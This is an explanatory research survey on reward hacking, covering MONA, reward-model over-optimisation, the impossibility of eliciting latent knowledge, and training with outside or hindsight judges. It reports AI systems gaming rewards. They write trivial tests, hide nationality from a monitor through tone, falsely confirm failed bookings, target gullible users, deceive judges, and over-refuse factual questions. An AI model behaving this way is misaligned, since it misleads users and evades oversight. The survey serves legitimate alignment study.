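These experiments show that the method works with neural networks as well as in the proof. They provide less evidence about human judges, because the supervisor was a program that answered instantly throughout roughly 100 million training steps. The blocks also stood apart from the apples. Kumar and colleagues point out that accidental tampering is harder to avoid when an agent's task requires it to talk to the supervisor. This applies to chatbots, whose task is to talk to the user.

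### Approval before the outcome

Many exploits take several steps, and an agent that plans ahead may accept a low score now to set up high ones later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent this with myopic optimisation and non-myopic approval, from which the method takes its name. The approver judges the action that the agent really carries out, but without seeing what it leads to. At each step the agent maximises

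$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approver's estimate of how much the action will help later. An ordinary agent would add all the rewards it goes on to receive. A MONA agent gets credit for the future only if the approver expects the action to be useful.

This would protect Bob, because the later rewards that make converting him worthwhile don't count towards the first step. Unlike a short horizon alone, it can also protect readers from clickbait, because an approver who expects clickbait to damage readers' trust can give it a low score immediately.

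The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each of the two settings that used language models, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to behave like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems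 for training to improve it.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average about 0.4. The MONA agent scored roughly that. The ordinary agent scored more by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor almost never caught. This agent described the same income and expenses more doubtfully for an English applicant, for whom the correct decision was always rejection, than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and kept everything else the same, the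 ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The monitor apparently didn't cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still left them out. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The remaining setting was a gridworld in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, ordinary training ended with this exploit in 91.5% of cases and MONA training in none. When the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always used the exploit, the agent unlearned it. This suggests that MONA changes what the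 agent gains from the exploit, rather than only making it harder to discover.

The researchers built all three settings to make such exploits likely, so the results are weak evidence of how common the exploits are elsewhere. But they show that a language model can learn such exploits from a standard form of training, without being told to deceive anyone.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Instead of having loan summaries rated directly, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model read each summary and make a decision, then gave the summary that decision's score. The exploit returned, even though the agent still maximised reward over only one step. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the hints.

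Freezing the decision-maker stopped the agent from coordinating with its later self, but the agent could still learn to steer the frozen model. The trial rewarded the hints because they led to a high-scoring outcome. An approver who was asked whether the summary was fair and useful would have had no reason to reward them.

Very accurate forecasts create the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an approver who consults a prediction market about how well each summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and push the price up. The approver would then reward the exploit without understanding it. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a person can see why the action is a good idea, not just on an accurate forecast of the final reward. This restricts the agent to plans that somebody understands.

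MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within a single step. The agent still gains by making an action look better to the approver than it is, and the paper's example is flattery in a chatbot's reply. In the programming task, an agent could also write code that checks for each known test and returns the expected answer. Asking the agent to explain its action may help the approver, but it also gives the agent another chance to mislead.

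### Can people judge actions in advance?

Both methods require people to judge actions whose results they haven't seen. Decoupled approval makes this harder because the proposed action may never happen, so the supervisor has to predict its consequences and may never find out whether the prediction was right. Uesato and colleagues note that the format of the question matters, because people can't sensibly rate a robot's individual motor commands but can rate a proposal to go to the kitchen. They also cite earlier systems that learned the Atari game *Bowling* and simple *Minecraft* levels from less than 15 minutes of feedback. Those systems were trained on people's approval of actions the systems had actually taken, and short games with visible goals are much easier to judge than career advice.

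Larger actions are easier for people to discuss but leave more room for harm within each one. A proposal to "improve the customer's satisfaction" could include a campaign of manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the approver can evaluate them and no single step can do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, these steps might have to be very short.

Decoupled approval is also difficult to use in conversation. To ask a user about a reply that the chatbot didn't send, developers have to show the user that reply, and reading it may influence the user as much as receiving it would. Developers could ask somebody else, but that person would be a separate evaluator. They also couldn't use clicks or continued use as feedback, because users produce these only in response to what the system showed them.

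Decoupling reduced performance only slightly in REALab, where the better decoupled agent scored 13.7, against 14.8 with secure rewards. How much performance MONA loses depends on the approver. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approver has perfect foresight, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval is based on the expert's expected results. But it would probably not have found the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to top players, because an agent trained this way gives up plans that nobody understands, including good ones.

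For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose exploits developers could usually detect and fix. The advice may already need revisiting. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR's observation that exploits became increasingly evident during the first half of 2025. However, developers still have a chance to fix the exploits that evaluators notice.

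### Work since MONA

Heath's follow-up tested imperfect approvers. In the box-pushing gridworld, he replaced the ideal approver with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and exploitative behaviour. The best run showed no exploits, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the ideal approver. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit anything. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the exploit back.

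Some newer methods for training language-model agents do the opposite of what MONA requires. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that rewarding only the final result of a long task leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, so agents find shortcuts. Researchers also want feedback on those steps to speed up learning, and the outcome is the easiest source of it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method that, after an attempt succeeds, credits each action according to how necessary it was. *AHEAD* (2026) gives a teacher model the environment's responses and uses the teacher's guidance to train the agent.

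This is reasonable when the agent can't influence how developers measure success, as in a board game. But if success is measured by a user's opinion at the end of a long conversation, the same method would give the most credit to the earlier messages that contributed most to that opinion, even if they did so by changing what the user wanted.

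## Experiments with reward models that are frozen during training

The most common kind of fixed evaluator is a reward model that developers stop updating before they train the agent. The agent can't alter the reward model, but it can still learn to produce answers that score higher than they should.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe how a reward model usually learns from comparisons. A starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The reward model, $R$, learns to give every answer a score that predicts these choices. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_0$ and $y_1$, the predicted probability that the labeller picks $y_0$ is

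$$P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big)}.$$

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point should win 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points should win 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The comparisons cover only the kind of answers that the starting model writes. As training changes the policy, the reward model must score answers unlike any it learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped helping.

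Ordinary noise has a milder effect. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of the true score and an independent random error, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any rise in the reward model's score is then a real improvement. Such noise makes progress smaller than it looks but never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline they observed to answers outside the training data.

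These errors matter even when developers record a person's preferences at the right time. A reward model trained on Bob's original judgments may have had little conspiracy content in its training data. If it overrates one kind, the agent will learn to show him that kind, and may turn him into a conspiracy theorist even though it gets no reward for changing his beliefs.

### The curves of 2022

Measuring the decline requires many human judgments, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a frozen proxy and checked the results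 with the gold model.

They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The curves use its square root, $d$. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the starting model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which gives a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold score then follows

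$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the curve looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | True score | Answers sampled per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 150 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 200 billion |
| 10 | 0 | more than $10^{43}$ |

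The true score peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and falls back to zero at $d=10$. Nobody could sample enough answers to reach $d=10$. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, so the longer run tested whether it held beyond that range.

Reinforcement learning can move much further, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its curve is

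$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

This curve falls more gradually after its peak than the best-of-$n$ curve does. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, while the best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. The coefficients differ between the two methods, so equal distances don't represent equal amounts of optimisation.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning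 curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Measurements from 2026

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with much newer models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a case where the reward came from grading answers against a checklist. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Lambert points out in his course on the method that a run like this looks healthy to developers who watch only the training reward.

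*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The proxies were language models that scored answers from 0 to 9. When the proxies gave scores without first writing out their reasoning, every policy eventually exploited its proxy severely. Increasing the proxy's size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters generally delayed this but didn't prevent it.

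Proxies that reasoned first only appeared to solve the problem. The gold scores of their policies kept rising, but when the researchers read one policy's answers, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge too. Its answers also did well on a public benchmark with a different model as judge. Gold scores kept rising only when the proxies had learned from the gold judge's own written reasoning, so the proxies may have picked up the judge's weaknesses as well. Experiments with a gold model can therefore underestimate the problem, because they miss any error that the gold model shares with the proxy.

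Developers also can't choose a good reward model just by testing its accuracy on stored comparisons. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of different sizes to choose between short stories, and used a frozen judge with 32 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on stored stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, they produced policies with a lower peak gold rating than judges that answered immediately. The gold rating is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. One policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. The two kinds of judge also differed in how the researchers had trained them, so reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peaks.

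### How much more labels help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others, so a policy can't do better on average than choosing the best of those. The best of $N$ such draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Leaving out a factor for how many of the answers are relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't be much more than

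$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log M\}}.$$

The returns from additional labels therefore diminish quickly. By this formula, raising the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 increases the best possible gain by about 40%. The divergence that the labels can support grows only with the logarithm of their number, so doubling it from its level at 600 labels would take 360,000. If developers allow more divergence than the labels can support, the policy gains nothing further from them and may begin to exploit the reward model's errors.

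Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. When the labels contained no noise, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and no labels came from people.

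### Why a capable agent may imitate its evaluator

More labels don't help if the labellers make the same mistake every time. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that answers questions about facts its evaluator may be unable to check. The evaluator makes its own best guess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't.

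A mistake is called learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true. Suppose an agent examines a program and is 95% sure that it contains a subtle bug, but expects the human reviewer to miss the bug 80% of the time. Answering "correct" will earn 0.8 on average and answering "faulty" will earn 0.2, so the agent earns more by giving the answer it has good reason to think is false.

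The theorem says that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent imitates the evaluator instead of reporting what it believes. "Robustly capable" means that the agent finds a policy with the highest possible reward however the probabilities in its environment change. The proof has two steps:

1. The reward is highest when the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, so the best policy gives the most probable verdict even where the truth is probably different.
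2. An earlier theorem shows that an agent this capable must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. It therefore represents the truth correctly, and its false answer is dishonest, not just mistaken.

The first step follows almost immediately from the definition of the reward. The second matters more, because it shows that a sufficiently capable agent can give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. The theorem doesn't imply that such an agent always lies, since imitating the evaluator produces the truth when the evaluator is right.

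Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent makes one decision for one reward, and that the best policy depends on the circumstances. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent observes its inputs correctly. Even then, the result holds for "almost all" environments, with some mathematical exceptions. No existing system meets the standard of robust capability. A weaker agent might stay honest because it hasn't noticed the pattern in its evaluator's mistakes, but developers can't rely on this as agents improve.

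The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing else that influences the reward. It therefore applies to an agent with no influence over its evaluator, so freezing the evaluator doesn't avoid the problem. Freezing might even make the mistakes easier to learn, since the same error earns the same reward every time. Replacing the evaluator with a paid rater, or with a perfect forecast of what Bob would have said without the agent, wouldn't help either if the resulting judgments contained learnable mistakes.

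Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful. If the reviewer misses 20% of bugs at random, "faulty" is still the best answer about a program that is almost certainly faulty. Developers could also train only on questions that the evaluator always gets right. However, a second theorem shows that training may still produce an imitator if the evaluator would make mistakes on other questions. As with the AI guarding the diamond, honesty and imitation earn the same feedback during training. This failure is only possible, whereas learnable mistakes during training guarantee it.

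The second theorem might not apply if training depended on something besides the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, but they don't offer a solution.

### Limiting drift and combining reward models

The standard precaution against over-optimisation is to penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. The agent then maximises

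$$R(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the policy closer to answers that the reward model has learned to score.

The penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent severe exploitation in their experiments, but *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that well-tuned training with a penalty remained stable. A variant that replaced the penalty with a reward for varied answers over-optimised badly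 in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, though similar divergence caused no immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model. A penalty can therefore help, but the safe distance varies between models, and developers need some measure of quality besides the reward model to find it.

Developers can also train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which this often reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models already differed before they were trained on comparisons. If only one model overrates an answer, averaging reduces the error, and developers can notice that the models disagree. But if every model overrates long answers by two points, the average does too, and the error causes no disagreement. Reward models that learn from the same labellers are likely to share the labellers' mistakes, which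 are the learnable mistakes that Friedl and colleagues worry about.

### Fresh labels and who gives them

Developers can correct errors on unfamiliar answers by asking people to judge the policy's new answers and training another reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with fresh labels before each, its gold score becomes

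$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single round peaks at about 1.4 when $d=2.7$. Four rounds covering the same distance would reach about 3.2. This calculation assumes that every round behaves like the first, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of training with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but most methods improved little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. The best approach was to keep all the old comparisons and restart the policy from the original model each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimisation. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little when the models were small, but helped more when they were larger.

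The gold model's preferences in these experiments were the same in the fourth round as in the first, regardless of what the policies had written in between, but real users' preferences may change. If developers collect new labels from people who have been talking to the agent, its messages can again affect its next reward by changing those people's opinions, which freezing the reward model had prevented.

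Suppose labellers choose between conspiracy content and ordinary news according to their current tastes. If 20% of them prefer conspiracy content, the formula for comparisons scores it about 1.4 points below news. If the agent's messages raise that share to 40%, the difference falls to 0.4 points. At 60%, conspiracy content scores 0.4 points above news, and the developers will train the next agent to prefer it. The first agent could cause this by accident, but if developers keep whichever agents get the most reward over several rounds, they may select agents that make their users easier to please.

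In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the judge never changed, so the benefit of fresh labels came from judging new answers. Developers could get much of the same benefit by having people who hadn't used the agent label its new answers. These people would correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers without passing on the agent's influence over its users, although they would still make predictable mistakes of their own.

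However, outsiders can't report how a user's preferences have changed. Only new answers from Derek would show that he now hates writing poetry. But new answers from Bob after his conversion would teach the model to reward that conversion, just as repeated recordings of his preferences would.

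## Experiments that train language models with outside or delayed judges

Developers who want to keep training agents on users' ratings could have an outside judge discard conversations in which the agent earned a good rating by harmful means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and it worked less well than they had expected.

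### Users' ratings with an outside veto

They simulated the users, because repeatedly deploying such a chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. A language model took the user's side of each conversation and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on both, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, in four settings:

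- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for habits such as gambling, drinking or theft.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
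- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks and agree with extreme opinions. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the chatbot mostly exploited judgments its users were already inclined to make. As with Charlie's unhealthy thoughts, a record of what users wanted at the start wouldn't have helped much in the therapy setting, but an outsider might have objected.

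Most real users probably wouldn't reward a therapist for praising their gambling, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% would. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It recognised them from notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it could also use less obvious clues. In a variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned to target people whose notes said they liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, and the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Harm to so few people barely changes an average, and the chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse than the original on public tests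 of flattery and toxic language.

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from public safety datasets to the training data. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so developers who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

They then added the outside judge. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before they could serve as training data. The researchers tried four versions:

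- a general question about whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully
- the same question with a written set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with the removal of every conversation above 2
- the general question again, with the removed conversations kept as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the versions was clearly best, and combining the last two didn't combine their benefits.

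An outside judge can veto particular behaviour, but users' ratings still determine which of the remaining behaviours the chatbot learns. The booking setting shows this most clearly. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Suppose that a user would give 3 for an honest report of the error, 7 for friendly doubts about the trip and 9 for a false confirmation. If the judge removes the false confirmations, the friendly doubts become the best-rated behaviour left. Honest reports become the best-rated behaviour only if the judge also removes the doubts and every other evasion that users rate above 3.

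GPT-4o-mini let many of these evasive conversations through, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as a form of deception. This may be because doubts about a trip look like ordinary advice.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot kept producing them because it had learned from the borderline conversations that passed. If users slightly prefer the more indulgent of two acceptable replies, training makes the chatbot more indulgent, possibly beyond the outside judge's limit. In three of the four versions, the chatbot received no penalty for crossing that limit because the filter only discarded the conversation.

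Replacing users' ratings with an outsider's scores would remove this incentive to produce whatever users like, but the outsider might not know whether the advice helped them.

### Judging after the consequences

The users in the booking setting liked the false confirmations only because they hadn't yet arrived at the airport. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore delayed the judgment until the judge had seen the conversation's consequences. Real consequences can take a long time and do damage, so the researchers used simulated ones, and they call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

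In their main setting, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television that can play 3D films, and would prefer the cheapest one that has it. The shop's chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask. In ordinary training, the judge scores the conversation as soon as it ends. In the new method:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
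2. A second model, the world model, works out whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
3. The judge sees this outcome and only then says which of two shops gave better service.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons.

The difference can be written as two averages. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world (including what the television can do), and $U(s,z)$ how well things turn out for a customer who acts on $z$ when the world is $s$. An immediate judgment estimates

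$$\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)],$$

where $b$ is what the customer now believes about the world. A judgment with hindsight estimates

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)],$$

where $P$ is the world model's prediction. In both cases the chatbot can affect what the customer buys. But exaggerating the television's features raises only the first average, because the second no longer depends on what the customer believes about them.

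Liang and colleagues measured the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. Training with immediate judgments raised one chatbot's ratings close to the maximum, while the true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight judgments, the ratings were lower but the true utility was 0.18.

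They then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of a chatbot. Half used the version trained on immediate judgments and half the version trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again:

| Average result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
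| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so developers who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The judge can still miss anything the outcome doesn't reveal. In one failed case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. The chatbot said that only the more expensive one had them. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so nothing in the outcome showed that the chatbot had misled the customer. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge sees every product's features, which would expose the false claim, but few judges outside a simulation would have that information.

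The chatbot's own model can even simulate the consequences. When this much smaller model served as the world model, the true utility was 0.12, only slightly worse than 0.18. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, because errors in the world model are independent of what the chatbot tells the customer. This is true only if the developers keep the world model separate from the chatbot. If the world model read the conversation, it might treat the chatbot's claim about 3D films as true and simulate a delighted customer. If training rewarded the same network for both advising and simulating, the network could also learn to simulate delighted customers whatever they bought. Independent errors can also do harm. If the world model wrongly predicted that cheap laptops would last ten years, the chatbot would learn to recommend them, just as an agent learns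 to exploit a frozen reward model.

Hindsight corrects a judge's false beliefs but doesn't prevent an AI from changing the judge's preferences. Liang and colleagues assume that what the customer wants stays the same. If Bob judged his own conversion in hindsight, he would approve of it, so this method would reward converting him, as the final-reward objective does. The developers could show the consequences to an outsider or ask what Bob's earlier self would have thought of them, but the method gives no basis for choosing between these options.

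### Telling the agent how suggestible its judge is

Another approach is to tell the agent about the judge's faults instead of correcting them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) pairs each training example with a description of whoever is scoring it. After training, the developers describe an ideal judge and hope the agent will behave as that judge would want, even though no such judge scored it during training.

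One of their two experiments concerned flattery. A model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The judge's suggestibility, $s$, set the reward for agreeing:

| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

During training, $s$ lay between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label gave the model the value of $s$. The researchers then tested the model with a label for a judge who was not suggestible at all. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. Labels assigned at random didn't help, so the benefit came from the information in the accurate labels. The results varied a lot between runs, and in three of the nine the model kept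 agreeing with wrong answers.

This is weak evidence that the method can overcome a bad judge, because many of the training judges were good enough to reward honesty. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it. If $s$ was spread evenly over its range, about half the examples rewarded honesty, and the model could identify them from the label. The final label was outside the training range, but the model only had to do what it had already learned to do for strict judges. Without labels, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so the model had no reason to check the sum. The researchers and the model also both know the answers to one-digit addition. For career advice, the developers might not know how suggestible the judge had been, in which case they couldn't write the label.

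The other experiment is closer to the hard case, because none of the training examples came from a good judge. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political texts written from four partisan viewpoints, each labelled with its viewpoint, and then asked for text under the label "unbiased". The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without labels. It had scored 82.0% before the training, so the labels recovered a little less than half of the loss. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training texts, and may have favoured its style.

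These experiments didn't test a further risk. An agent trained this way learns to agree with suggestible judges and uses the label to determine when to stop agreeing. The chatbot in the therapy setting learned similar behavior from notes about its users. If a deployed agent is given a strict judge's label but its user is plainly gullible, it may respond to the user instead of the label.

### Language models as outside judges

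Most of the outside judges in these experiments were themselves language models, which cost much less than people and can't be influenced through personal contact. However, a single model judge has the same weaknesses every time, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them during training, whereas it usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using frozen judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smallest model's solutions to new problems before training and 91% after, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Better judges were generally fooled less, but none raised accuracy by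 more than about four percentage points. Rewarding a somewhat larger model for truly correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge had been limiting that model's improvement. The smallest model didn't detectably improve even with correct rewards.

Judges from different companies tend to accept the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers. Its approval of those answers rose from 72% to 94%, although only about 20% were correct. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. The effect was much smaller when the model could reason, and it disappeared on a set of factual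 questions that the model already answered well.

Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so a judge that solves 93% of such problems should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The judge reaches its own answer before the agent's output can affect it, so it is protected for the same reason that a counterfactual oracle's readers are. However, the method needs questions with one short answer. It doesn't suit a therapist's reply, which can be good without matching the judge's own.

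A judge can also do damage by being too strict about one subject. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training data about the capitals of former states. The model trained with this judge then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire, but still named the capital of Kazakhstan. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right.

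The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal this. A majority vote of five judges did similar damage because the judges shared the doubt. By contrast, very little of a judge's knowledge carried over to new questions, where it corrected about one answer in a hundred. If the result extends beyond factual questions, a judge that disapproved of a dozen people like Derek could teach an agent to discourage everyone who wanted to be a poet.

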